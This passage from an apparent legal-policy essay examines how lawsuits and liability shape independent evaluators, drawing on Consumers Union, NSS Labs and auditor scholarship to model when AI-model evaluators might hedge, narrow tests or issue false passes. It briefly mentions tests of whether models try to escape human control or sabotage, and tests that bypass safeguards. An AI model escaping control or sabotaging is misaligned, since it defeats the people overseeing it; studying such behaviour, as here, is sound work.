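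The panel thought a jury could reasonably conclude that CU had kept testing until it got the result it wanted. It also accepted evidence of a financial motive. CU had spent about $30 million on a new headquarters around 1988, which the trial judge said left it "financially overextended", and it later used the Samurai story in its fundraising. CU took no money from carmakers, but an evaluator funded by subscriptions and donations can still profit from an alarming review.

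Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for eleven judges of the same court who wanted to rehear the case, warned that forcing CU to trial would be "the death of consumer ratings". He argued that CU had told its readers about the change of course, and that testers who suspect a flaw should design a test to expose it. If a new kind of clothes dryer sometimes caught fire, he wrote, nobody would call it fraud to test it with more flammable laundry. He seems right about the method. AI evaluators also keep changing their prompts until a model misbehaves, and it would be strange to treat the search itself as evidence of dishonesty. But evaluators have to report how hard they had to try, and CU's word "easily" poorly described a car that had got through 37 runs on the original course.

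The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2003, and the parties settled in July 2004, shortly before trial. Suzuki received no money. CU issued a "clarification" that its word "easily" referred to severe turns in its tests and that it never meant to suggest the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving. Both sides agreed not to mention the test or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, although CU could still discuss them in its articles. Guest said CU had not retracted or corrected anything, while a Suzuki vice president said the settlement had restored the company's reputation.

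CU had meanwhile been fighting a similar suit from Isuzu over the Trooper, another SUV that had tipped in its tests. Parloff reported that in April 2000 a jury found some of the magazine's statements false but awarded Isuzu nothing. According to a newspaper report that Kozinski cited, CU had spent more than $10 million on the Isuzu and Suzuki cases by September 1999, and the two carmakers more than $25 million. The Isuzu trial had not yet begun, and the Suzuki case would last almost five more years. CU therefore spent more than the Warhol foundation's $7 million, though on two lawsuits by much larger opponents. The joint statement that ended the Suzuki case, reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004), did not provide for reimbursing legal fees.

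Ronald Collins, a free-speech scholar at the First Amendment Center, considered the Suzuki settlement a loss for the press because publishers would still have to think about the time and cost before running such a story. CU doesn't seem to have become timid, though. It publicized its rollover findings about the Trooper in 1996, the same year Suzuki sued, and criticized Sharper Image's air purifiers while the Suzuki case was still in court. But these examples include only findings that CU published, so they can't show whether its lawyers persuaded it to withhold others.

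### Sharper Image pays the bill

*Consumer Reports* found in 2002 and 2003 that the Ionic Breeze, an air purifier sold by the retailer Sharper Image, was quiet but did not work. The product line had brought in 16% of the company's sales in 2001. Sharper Image sued in September 2003, claiming the tests were unfair and inappropriate for its device.

CU used California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant sued over public speech get a weak case dismissed early. Judge Maxine Chesney dismissed the suit in November 2004 after finding no reasonable probability that Sharper Image could prove its claims, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Libel suit over Sharper Image product review dismissed* (2004). Boehland's *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union* reports that the company later withdrew its appeal and paid CU $525,000 for legal fees and other costs.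 The lawsuit revealed that Sharper Image had been paying a researcher $6,000 a month for work that supported sales of the Ionic Breeze.

The Sharper Image suit was dismissed after 14 months, while Suzuki's lasted eight years. The anti-SLAPP law explains part of the difference, but Suzuki also had a stronger case. It had videotape of CU's staff cheering and a former employee who said that CU was honest 99.9% of the time and that the Samurai test was the exception. Sharper Image had no comparable evidence. An early-dismissal law helps an evaluator most when the evaluator's own records don't suggest bias.

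### What kept Consumers Union going

The most obvious reason Consumers Union (CU, now called Consumer Reports) kept publishing critical reviews despite lawsuits is that the companies it criticized did not fund it. In the year to May 2025, subscriptions, newsstand and other sales brought in $208.3 million of its $244.4 million in operating revenue, according to Consumer Reports' *Financials*. Donors supplied most of the rest. A carmaker angry about a review could sue, but it had no fee to withhold. Readers also buy the magazine partly for its negative reviews, so CU would probably have lost sales if it had stopped criticizing products.

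CU also buys what it tests, so a manufacturer can't punish a bad review by refusing to send the next model. Its shoppers, some of them anonymous, pay full retail price in ordinary stores, and it accepts no samples, according to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*. It expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services. When Suzuki released a Samurai with a softer suspension during the 1988 tests, CU got one and tested that too.

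Because CU had not signed anything to obtain the products, Suzuki and Bose could not accuse it of breaking a confidentiality agreement. They had to challenge what it had published, where they faced the actual malice rule. CU now has more contractual ties to manufacturers. It began licensing its articles to brands around 2016 and its recommendations for use in advertisements in 2020, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). It also sells data subscriptions to manufacturers. The advertisements must link to a summary of the product's strengths and weaknesses, which is an unusually good safeguard, but a company like LG, which has licensed ratings for several years, could now stop paying CU.

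Strong speech protection mattered, since Bose would have kept its award without it. But the defense was still expensive. CU spent eight years in court in the Suzuki case, even though it could rely on the Bose precedent throughout.

Reserves are probably necessary for a defense that costs $10 million, but they don't explain why an organization would want to spend them on one. CU had net assets of $331.4 million in May 2025, but the similarly wealthy Warhol foundation still closed its board. The 2025 figure also doesn't show what CU could afford in 1999. Insurance may help an evaluator survive any single case, but Kozinski doubted that it solves the underlying problem, because insurers charge higher premiums to publishers that attract lawsuits.

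### CrowdStrike tries to stop a test

NSS Labs, which tested security software, had much closer ties to the vendors it judged. It sold them private tests and also ran public tests, whose results it sold to software buyers. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon, a program that detects attacks on computers, and to report the results privately. CrowdStrike complained that the testing was inaccurate, so NSS ran a second round. While the two companies were discussing a third, NSS announced that it would include Falcon in a public test.

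CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS got Falcon through a CrowdStrike customer called Constellation. CrowdStrike sued on February 10, 2017, and asked for an emergency order blocking publication. NSS was due to present the results four days later at the RSA Conference, a major security industry event. *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, sets out three main claims.

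CrowdStrike argued that NSS had broken the private testing contract, which barred NSS from keeping CrowdStrike's confidential information to perform a public test without written approval. CrowdStrike read this as ruling out any public test of Falcon. It also accused NSS of getting Constellation to violate CrowdStrike's license terms, which prohibited third-party access and "any competitive analysis" of the product. Finally, it said NSS had misappropriated trade secrets about how Falcon detects threats.

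The judge found nearly all of CrowdStrike's arguments unconvincing. He reasoned that the public test did not breach the contract if NSS had used nothing confidential from the private one. He saw no evidence that NSS knew the terms of Constellation's license, and an order could not prevent any breach by Constellation because it would already have happened. He read the unpublished report and found no trade secrets in it, because NSS's "black box" tests measured how Falcon handled attacks without revealing how it worked. The only plausible part of the contract claim was that NSS had failed to return or destroy the software, and CrowdStrike could seek ordinary damages for that.

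The judge also thought that blocking the report would hurt NSS more than publishing it would hurt CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike could publicly rebut a bad test, but NSS could not recover from a delay, because nobody would want results for old products once new ones were on the market. He wrote that NSS's business would be in jeopardy if any vendor that disputed its methods could stop it from publishing. AI models go out of date at least as fast as antivirus programs did in 2017, so a temporary order against an AI evaluator could easily make its report worthless.

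The judge denied the order on February 13 and NSS published the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. Falcon placed 12th of 13 products and received a "caution" rating. The Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails* reported that NSS charged $2,500 for the full comparison or $750 for the report on a single company. Cylance, which placed third, promptly advertised its "recommended" rating in a press release.

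The lawsuit continued after the ruling until CrowdStrike and NSS settled in 2019 on confidential terms. NSS withdrew the Falcon rating, saying that its testing had been incomplete and that the product had not been properly configured. NSS's explanation doesn't show whether it had found a real error or had agreed to admit one to end the case. CrowdStrike had complained about accuracy from the beginning, so a real error is quite possible.

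NSS shut down in October 2020, more than a year after the settlement, and blamed the effects of the Covid pandemic. Legal costs may have already weakened the company, but there is no good evidence that the lawsuit caused the closure.

The private contract made NSS easier to sue, though it did not stop the report. A company suing for breach of contract has to show that the evaluator broke a promise and caused damage, but not that the report was false or that the evaluator knew it was false. The rule that protected CU in the Bose case therefore helps little against such a claim. An AI evaluator that signs a non-disclosure agreement to test an unreleased model faces the same risk.

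### License terms that forbid testing

CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis is a DeWitt clause, a software license term that forbids customers from publishing performance tests without the vendor's permission. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, he and his colleagues published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then changed its license to forbid publishing such results, and other database companies adopted similar terms.

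These clauses undermine the advantage that CU gets from shopping anonymously. Anyone can buy a toaster and test it without promising the manufacturer anything, but a software customer usually has to accept a license before the program will run. An evaluator that publishes despite such a clause may be breaking a contract even if its results are accurate.

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms that stop customers from assessing a product's performance, but only in standard-form contracts. It therefore offers little protection to an evaluator that has individually negotiated the terms of its access. The Delaware judge cited the act as evidence that the public has an interest in tests of product performance, but did not decide whether it voided CrowdStrike's own clause.

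### When a warning label counts as a fact

*Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* was a dispute over the labels a security program gives to other software. In 2016, Malwarebytes began blocking two of Enigma's programs and labeling them "malicious", a "threat" and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma, which sold competing security software, sued for false advertising, among other things. It said that its programs were harmless and that Malwarebytes was trying to drive away Enigma's customers.

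A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the labels were opinions, which a court cannot find true or false. In 2023 a divided Ninth Circuit panel partly disagreed. It held that people can check whether a program is "malicious" or a "threat" by examining what it does, at least when a security company uses the words to describe software to its customers. The panel still considered "potentially unwanted" an opinion, because it depends on what a particular user wants. The dissenting judge thought all these labels were too subjective to be proved false.

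The majority's reasoning makes the word "threat" easier to sue over when an expert evaluator uses it. If an ordinary user calls a program a threat in an online review, readers will probably take it as a complaint, but they assume a specialist company has found something specific. An AI evaluator that calls a model "unsafe" could face the same argument, and would be better off saying which tests the model failed and how often. Kozinski made the related point in the Suzuki case that readers who have the facts behind an opinion can judge it for themselves.

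The decision returned the case to the trial court and allowed Enigma to pursue the claims, but it did not establish that Malwarebytes had lied. It is an imperfect guide to independent evaluation because the false advertising claim depended on the two companies being competitors. Malwarebytes stood to gain customers by warning people away from Enigma.

### What separates the survivors

| Organization | Income | Contract with the company or owner it judged | Legal defense | Outcome |
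|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union | Mostly readers and donors | None needed for testing | No damages paid in 15 suits by 2004, but over $10 million spent on two of them | Still testing |
| NSS Labs | Vendors and buyers of its reports | Yes, for private tests | Defeated the emergency order, then settled and withdrew its rating | Closed in 2020, citing Covid |
| Malwarebytes | Its own security software | None behind the disputed labels | Won dismissal, then lost much of the appeal | Stayed in business |
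| Warhol board | Its parent foundation | Yes, with a promise not to sue | Both suits withdrawn after nearly $7 million in costs | Dissolved in 2012 |

The two organizations that lasted, CU and Malwarebytes, needed to keep giving verdicts to stay in business, and they took no money from the people they judged. Malwarebytes could hardly sell security software that never flagged anything. The Warhol board also took no money from the owners it disappointed, so financial independence was not enough to save it. Its parent foundation could close the board and continue its main work, but CU could not have continued without product testing.

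Testers also seem better off without a contract with the company they test, more because this rules out certain legal claims than because it predicts survival. An AI evaluator that tests public models through an ordinary account, and pays for the testing with donations, is in a fairly similar position to CU, apart from any terms of service it has to accept. Once it signs an agreement to see an unreleased model, its legal position looks more like NSS's.

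But this group is very small, and its members differ in almost every way. CU was older, richer and far better known than NSS, and any of these differences might explain why it lasted. NSS may have closed for reasons unrelated to CrowdStrike, in which case its closure is not evidence about whether testers survive lawsuits. CU is also the obvious example because it survived for so long. A small magazine that folded after its first threatening letter would have left no Supreme Court ruling, and nobody knows how many such magazines there were.

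## How the threat of a lawsuit changes what an evaluator reports

An evaluator that expects a lawsuit may soften its report, and court records won't show the change. Legal scholars have studied two pressures that an AI evaluator faces. Work on gatekeeper liability covers when the law should punish an auditor or a bank for failing to stop a client's misconduct, and work on chilling effects covers why people keep quiet even when the law is on their side.

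### Liability for letting wrongdoers through

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who won't sign false accounts, for example, makes it harder for a company to sell its shares. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, summarizes Kraakman's three conditions for a good gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct, do so more cheaply than the authorities, and already have its own reason to try. AI evaluators often have the expertise, but they can block a release only if a law, a contract or a buyer requires their approval. Otherwise, a developer loses little when an evaluator refuses to write a report.

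The biggest problem is gatekeepers' own incentives. In *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, Coffee (2019) argues that investors rely on the auditor, but the company's managers usually choose it, and they may prefer an undemanding audit. Investors also can't easily tell a good audit from a mediocre one, so the auditor may decide to compete by charging less and being accommodating. Coffee says the traditional account overlooks who does the hiring when it assumes that an auditor would be foolish to risk a reputation built over decades and many clients for one client's fee. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) describe a similar pull on firms that help companies comply with the law, because these firms have growing client revenue to protect.

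The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 drew wide attention to this problem. Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* that during the 1990s the expected legal cost of going along with managers' misbehavior fell while the benefits rose. Companies then had to correct their published earnings more often.

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, pointed out that raising gatekeepers' liability may drive away honest clients. Suppose one developer in ten is hiding a problem that will cost its evaluator $1 million in damages (these numbers are illustrative). An evaluator that can't tell which one it is has to charge each of the ten an extra $100,000. The nine honest developers may decide that the report isn't worth the higher price, while the tenth still wants a clean report to conceal its problem. Hamdani also expected liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, so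 the net effect depends on how well they can identify the clients that are hiding problems. If the law requires every developer to buy an audit, the honest ones can't opt out, but they still pay more because of the dishonest one.

### Keeping quiet when the law is on your side

A chilling effect, in the usual legal sense, occurs when fear of legal trouble deters someone from doing something lawful. Schauer (1978) gave the standard account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, and Penney (2022) sets it out and criticizes it in *Understanding Chilling Effects*. Courts make mistakes, so even a speaker who knows that a statement is lawful must consider that a judge might disagree. A rational speaker will therefore hold back some lawful statements. Schauer considered the theory a branch of decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty.

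The expense of a lawsuit can deter people even if they are sure to win. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court worried that critics of officials would withhold true criticism because they doubted they could prove it in court or feared the cost of doing so. Justice Elena Kagan separated these fears in a 2023 opinion about threats, quoted in Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*. A speaker may misjudge whether the words are lawful, expect the legal system to get it wrong, or fear, "in any event, [...] incurring legal costs", a fear that better judges would not reduce.

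Penney thinks the standard account assumes that people calculate more than they do. Experiments suggest that people often don't weigh costs and benefits, many don't know the relevant law, and studies of criminal punishment usually find that it deters only weakly. Penney also found a chilling effect where there was no obvious legal threat. Views of 47 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, which were legal to read, fell by about 25% in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed US internet surveillance. Views of comparison groups of articles did not drop significantly.

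This objection is fair for individual researchers, who may fear lawsuits more than the odds justify or may not think about them at all. It is weaker for an organization with a lawyer and a board that wants to know what the worst case would cost.

It is hard to prove that a particular person held back. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticizes the Supreme Court for never setting a test for when a claim of chilled speech is sufficient. The Court has dismissed some claims as merely subjective, but has struck down some laws without proof that they had silenced anyone.

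### A model of the evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator believes that a system is unsafe. It can report a fail, report a pass that it believes to be false, or decline the work and give up the fee. The two reports have these expected costs:

- **Fail:** (chance of a suit × defense cost) + (chance of losing the client × value of future work)
- **False pass:** chance that harm surfaces × chance that victims can recover × damages

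The cost of a fail includes no damages, on the assumption that the evaluator wins every lawsuit over a correct verdict.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An evaluator earns a fee of $0.5 million. If it fails the system, it faces a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $7 million to defend, about what the Warhol foundation spent, and a 30% chance of losing $1 million of future work. If it wrongly passes the system, there is a 2% chance that harm surfaces and, if it does, a 10% chance that victims can recover $50 million from the evaluator.

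A fail therefore costs the evaluator $0.65 million ($0.35 million in expected legal bills and $0.30 million in lost work), compared with $0.10 million for a false pass.

| Illustrative case, in $ million | Cost of a fail | Cost of a false pass | Fee left after a fail | Fee left after a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Defense cost cut to $0.3 million | 0.315 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.40 |
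| Client cannot drop the evaluator | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Both changes | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.485 | 0.40 |

In the baseline case, the evaluator loses money by reporting truthfully, breaks even by declining the work, and makes $0.40 million by lying. An evaluator that refuses to lie will decline if it foresees the loss, and the developer can then hire a less scrupulous one.

Protecting an evaluator from either legal defense costs or the loss of the developer's business makes an honest report profitable, but a dishonest one still earns more. A law that gets weak suits dismissed early, like the one Consumers Union used against Sharper Image, can reduce defense costs, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator. The evaluator earns more from an honest report only when it is protected from both losses.

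This result depends on the numbers assumed. If victims had a 40% chance of recovering, a false pass would cost the evaluator $0.40 million, and either change alone would make an honest fail cost less than that. If the chance of a suit were 1%, stopping the client from dropping the evaluator would be enough, because a fail would then cost only $0.07 million. Choosing between the reforms would require realistic figures for AI evaluators.

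### Driven out without losing a case

The evaluator in the example never loses in court, so its expected legal cost of $0.35 million is entirely the cost of defending itself. That average understates the danger to a small organization. If the risks are independent, an evaluator that delivers 20 adverse verdicts, each with a 5% chance of a suit, has a 64% chance of facing at least one. Defending a single suit costs $7 million, which could bankrupt a nonprofit with $3 million in the bank even if all 20 verdicts were correct.

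Even a very large firm may pay to end a case it is winning. Coffee recounts that a US judge cleared the accounting firm PwC in a suit brought by investors in the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. PwC still contributed $50 million to the settlement to avoid an appeal.

Evaluators usually accept a job before they know what they will find, so they have to consider whether honest reporting is profitable on average. Suppose, again for illustration, that testing uses up $0.4 million of the $0.5 million fee. An evaluator that always reports honestly then makes $0.1 million on each safe system and $0.65 million less on each unsafe one. It loses money overall if more than about 15% of the systems it examines are unsafe. Honest evaluators therefore find it harder to stay in business in a riskier industry, where the public has more need of them.

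### Too much liability for false passes

If an evaluator profits from lying, lawmakers could make it easier for victims to sue. Suppose the chance that victims recover rises from 10% to 100% and nothing else changes. A false pass now costs the evaluator $1 million, so lying no longer pays. But a candid fail still costs $0.65 million, more than the fee, so the evaluator declines the work instead of reporting the truth. As long as a candid fail costs more than the evaluator earns, raising the cost of a false pass can't get the evaluator to report a fail.

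The law requires banks to guard against money laundering, and Huang describes banks pulling out of Caribbean countries rather than risking liability for customers there. Customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access to banking. An AI evaluator could similarly avoid testing whether models can help make biological weapons and stick to safer subjects, and the most dangerous capabilities would then get the least outside scrutiny.

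When failing a system costs an evaluator little, the greater danger is that it will be too cautious. An evaluator rarely knows for certain that a system is unsafe. With both of the protections in the example, a fail costs $15,000, while a pass costs $100,000 times the chance that the system is unsafe. The evaluator therefore saves money by failing any system that it thinks has more than a 15% chance of being unsafe. If victims were certain to recover damages, the threshold would fall to 1.5%, and the evaluator would reject many safe systems. Protections that reduce the cost of a correct fail also reduce the cost of a false one, because the evaluator pays the same legal bills and loses the same client in either case.

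Online platforms already behave this way with copyright complaints. According to Huang, they often take down the material because they could be liable for keeping it up and don't get the full benefit of hosting it. Huang also warns that strict gatekeepers may divert wrongdoers elsewhere. Similarly, a developer with something to hide could look for a more lenient evaluator.

Pritchard (2005) argued in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability* that reducing auditors' liability in certain areas might produce more accurate and useful financial statements, or equally accurate ones at a lower cost. That seems plausible for some kinds of liability, but in the model, abolishing liability altogether would remove the penalty for a false pass. Auditors' mistakes can also lead to enormous losses. According to Coffee, a US court ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect fraud at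 Colonial Bank, and it is hard to see why the bank's victims should have borne all of that loss.

### Hedged and narrow reports

An evaluator that doesn't want to lie or lose the client can write a vague report, calling a dangerous result "an area for further study" or qualifying it heavily. Such a report is hard to sue over because it contains no clear accusation for a developer to challenge and no clear assurance for victims to cite.

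Suppose a hedged report on an unsafe system brings a 0.5% chance of a suit, a 5% chance of losing the client and a 1% chance that victims can recover damages once harm surfaces. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the hedge has an expected cost of $95,000, slightly less than a false pass and far less than a candid fail. These numbers are illustrative too, and small changes could make the hedge cost more than the false pass. With both protections in place, the hedge is still cheaper than a candid fail, but only by $3,500, and most evaluators would probably rather say what they think.

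Penney's theory fits hedging better than the standard account does. Penney argues that people under pressure often conform to what others expect rather than fall silent. Evaluators could therefore pick up a cautious way of writing from each other, without anyone calculating the odds of a lawsuit.

An evaluator can also limit its legal risk by examining less. Cunningham argues in *Beyond Liability* that the emphasis on liability discourages gatekeepers from taking on jobs that the public wants done, such as detecting fraud. An AI evaluator could agree to run only the tests the developer specifies, or could skip testing whether the model tries to escape human control. Its report might be entirely accurate but would miss the main danger.

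Recording a suspicion can itself create legal risk. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) considers a bank that suspects fraud while helping a company sell shares. To escape liability, that bank may have to investigate more thoroughly than one that noticed no warning signs. Tuch examines a proposal to give gatekeepers such as this bank immunity if they report their suspicions to a regulator. Broad immunity would encourage them to report but would also weaken their reason to keep investigating afterwards.

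A reader who learns that an evaluator found no evidence of danger can't easily tell whether the evaluator searched hard or deliberately avoided looking. Many qualifications are honest, such as METR's wide margins of error for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a ban on hedging wouldn't help. Evaluators would help readers more by publishing which tests they wanted to run, which they ran, and who decided.

### What the model leaves out

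Reputation could make lying much more expensive. If a scandal would cost the evaluator $30 million in future business (another illustrative figure), the 2% chance of harm surfacing adds $0.6 million to the cost of a false pass. A false pass then costs $0.70 million, which is more than a fail costs, but both cost more than the fee. The evaluator won't lie, but it may decline the job unless its candor attracts other work.

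Coffee doubts that a reputation for toughness helps an auditor when managers do the hiring. But auditors do lose clients over scandals. South African companies began cutting ties with KPMG after revelations about its work for the politically connected Gupta family.

The model omits professional norms, which discourage lying because many people would be ashamed to sign a false report. But they also have careers to consider. Coffee cites a UK finding that two-thirds of finance chiefs at large companies had previously worked for one of the four biggest accounting firms. An auditor who hopes to join a client has a personal reason to be agreeable, even if a strict report would be better for the audit firm. AI researchers could face the same temptation, since the companies they test are also potential employers.

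Insurance spreads the cost of lawsuits over all of an evaluator's reports. If the premium doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds, and the evaluator pays only the first $0.3 million of any defense, it faces a cost of $0.315 million for a fail when it decides what to report. Insurance then has much the same effect as the cut in defense costs in the table, and it also protects a small evaluator from sudden bankruptcy. But the insurer may raise the premium after a suit. A policy that covers damages to victims also reduces what a false pass costs the evaluator, so insurance doesn't necessarily encourage candid reporting. Experiments and market data on auditors give some idea of which incentives matter in practice.

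Mission-driven staff may accept a financial loss to report a danger, and donors may reward them for it. In the starting example, staff would have to value the truth at more than $0.55 million to report a fail instead of a false pass. But they may be especially anxious to keep their access to the next model, even if they charge no fee. Staff who joined because they fear AI may also be too quick to report a fail when the evidence is thin, and developers would be right to complain about that.

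## Legal claims an AI evaluator can face and the threats made so far

A developer might sue an evaluator over an unfavorable report, and a victim might sue after an evaluator wrongly passes a system. Their chances of winning depend on what each would have to prove. American law protects honest criticism unusually well, so a developer may do better with a claim that doesn't depend on whether the report is true.

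### Claims in which truth is no defense

A claim for breach of contract, like CrowdStrike's against NSS Labs, needs only a broken promise and a resulting loss. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a campaign worker anonymity and then named him. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing over the broken promise, even though the papers had printed the truth. An evaluator would be in a similar position if it signed a non-disclosure agreement, found that a safeguard failed in 14 of 50 attempts, and published that figure without permission. Its best defense would be that the agreement did not cover the information, for example because it was already public.

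A developer would find it harder to sue an evaluator for careless work. The software company Compuware paid the rating agency Moody's to rate its debt, then sued for breach of contract and defamation after a downgrade. In *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Moody's. It held that Compuware had to prove actual malice even for the contract claim, because the complaint was really about the content of the rating. The ruling is a close precedent for a developer suing an evaluator it hired, and it favors evaluators. But it comes from a single appeals court, and a contract that specified exactly which tests to run might be easier to enforce.

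An evaluator that uses an ordinary customer account is bound only by the developer's terms of service. These commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which many safety tests try to do. But the developer would struggle to prove damages, because the test itself costs the developer almost nothing and the real loss comes from how people react to the results.

A developer can also sue over an accurate report under trade secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the evaluator obtained it improperly or disclosed it in breach of a duty. The act does not count reverse engineering as improper, so an evaluator that learns something by querying a public model has a strong defense. An evaluator with inside access is more exposed. Reporting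 only that a safety filter failed reveals little, as the Delaware judge concluded about NSS Labs' black-box tests, but explaining why it failed could reveal the filter's design.

EU law and the UK rules derived from it make an exception for someone who discloses a trade secret in the public interest to reveal wrongdoing. The American act is narrower, and its immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer would not cover a public report.

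The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. PYMNTS noted that recent precedent has narrowed it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington concluded that researchers who broke hiring websites' terms by creating fake accounts to test for discrimination would not be committing a crime under the act.

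An evaluator that asks a chatbot forbidden questions through its own account therefore has a good defense, but one that gets into the developer's servers or another customer's data does not. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on whether the person knew the access was unauthorized, but Parliament passed it without a defense for good-faith research.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. To win a claim against an evaluator, a developer would have to show that the safeguard the evaluator bypassed was such a measure. Breaking the encryption on a model's software fits that description much better than getting around a chatbot's refusals with clever prompts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, largely because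 it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from this law. That suggests ordinary prompting often doesn't violate Section 1201, but a developer could still argue otherwise in court.

### Claims that the report is false

Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms the company's reputation, plus some degree of fault by the evaluator. A leading AI company would probably count as a public figure and have to prove actual malice, the requirement that Bose failed to meet in its case against Consumers Union. Defamation fits an accusation about the company's conduct better than a finding about its model.

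The developer would sue for product disparagement over criticism of the model itself. It would usually have to identify particular sales it lost because of the report. The Haring collectors failed to do this, and a developer with millions of subscribers would also find it difficult, because subscribers leave for many reasons.

A developer could also sue for interference with its business if an evaluator warned a customer or a government agency about a model and the buyer pulled out. The developer would have to show that the evaluator knowingly disrupted the deal by improper means. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, giving someone truthful information is proper. An evaluator that can prove its findings therefore has a good defense against all three claims.

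Whether a defamation claim against an evaluator succeeds depends largely on whether the court sees the finding as fact or opinion. Writing "in our opinion" isn't enough to protect a finding, because the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a person can sue over an opinion if it implies a factual claim that can be proved false.

| Finding | Fact or opinion | What the case would turn on |
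|---|---|---|
| "The safeguard failed in 14 of 50 attempts" | Fact | The evaluator's logs |
| "This model can assist with making a pathogen" | Mostly fact | What "assist" means, and whether the test measured it |
| "This model is too dangerous to release" | Mostly opinion, if the report gives its reasons | Whether the words imply evidence that the report leaves out |
| "The developer hid the failed tests" | Fact | What the developer did, and why the evaluator believed it |

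Courts have protected scientists who draw disputed conclusions from real data. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies sued over a journal article that associated a rival's product with lower mortality. The Second Circuit treated the article's conclusions as opinion because scientists still disagreed about the question and the article accurately described its data and methods. The Third Circuit reached a similar result in *Pacira v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023), a suit over papers that drew unfavorable conclusions about a company's painkiller.

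AI evaluation has no settled methods either, so this reasoning should cover a conclusion that a model gives meaningful help with a dangerous task. It wouldn't protect an evaluator that invented its data. Both cases also involved scientific journals, while AI evaluators often publish on their own websites. The Enigma ruling that "threat" can be a factual claim suggests some judges will be stricter.

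English law is tougher on critics than US law because the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement of fact is true, and there is no actual malice rule. The British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh over a 2008 newspaper article that said it promoted "bogus" treatments. Singh spent about two years on the case before the Court of Appeal ruled that his words were opinion and the association dropped its suit. The Defamation Act 2013 now requires companies to show serious financial loss and protects people who reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. Each EU country has its own defamation laws, so a report read across Europe could lead to suits under several of them.

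### Claims from people who relied on a pass

Someone who loses money after relying on a favorable report can sue the evaluator for negligent misrepresentation. They have to show that the report was wrong, the evaluator was careless, and they justifiably relied on the report and lost money as a result. They also have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, which often decides the case.

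In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent, and supplied 32 copies for it to show to lenders and others. A lender lost money relying on the certificate, but New York's highest court refused to let it sue for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed a claim for fraud, which could cover accountants who did not genuinely believe what they certified.

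Section 552 of the *Restatement* is somewhat more favorable to victims. It allows claims by a limited group of people whom the evaluator meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. California's Supreme Court adopted this approach for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which matters because several leading AI companies are based there. If an evaluator knows that the developer will show the evaluation report to a hospital chain deciding whether to buy a model, the chain may be able to sue, but a business that merely finds the report online probably can't.

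Mandatory audits could widen the group of people who can sue an evaluator. Under Section 552, when someone has a public duty to supply information, everyone the duty is meant to protect may have a claim. Victims could argue that Illinois created its annual audits for their benefit, while the auditor would reply that its only duty was to the developer that hired it. Courts haven't had a chance to decide this because the mandate doesn't begin until 2028.

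These limits concern financial losses, and courts are more willing to hear claims about physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine for carelessly endorsing the shoes. A developer that puts an evaluator's name in its advertisements could expose the evaluator to a similar claim.

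The best protection against all of these claims is a narrow statement that the evaluator can prove. "We found no sign of sabotage in 200 test runs" remains true even if the model sabotages something a year later, unlike "this model is safe." The evaluator can also state who may rely on the report and for what.

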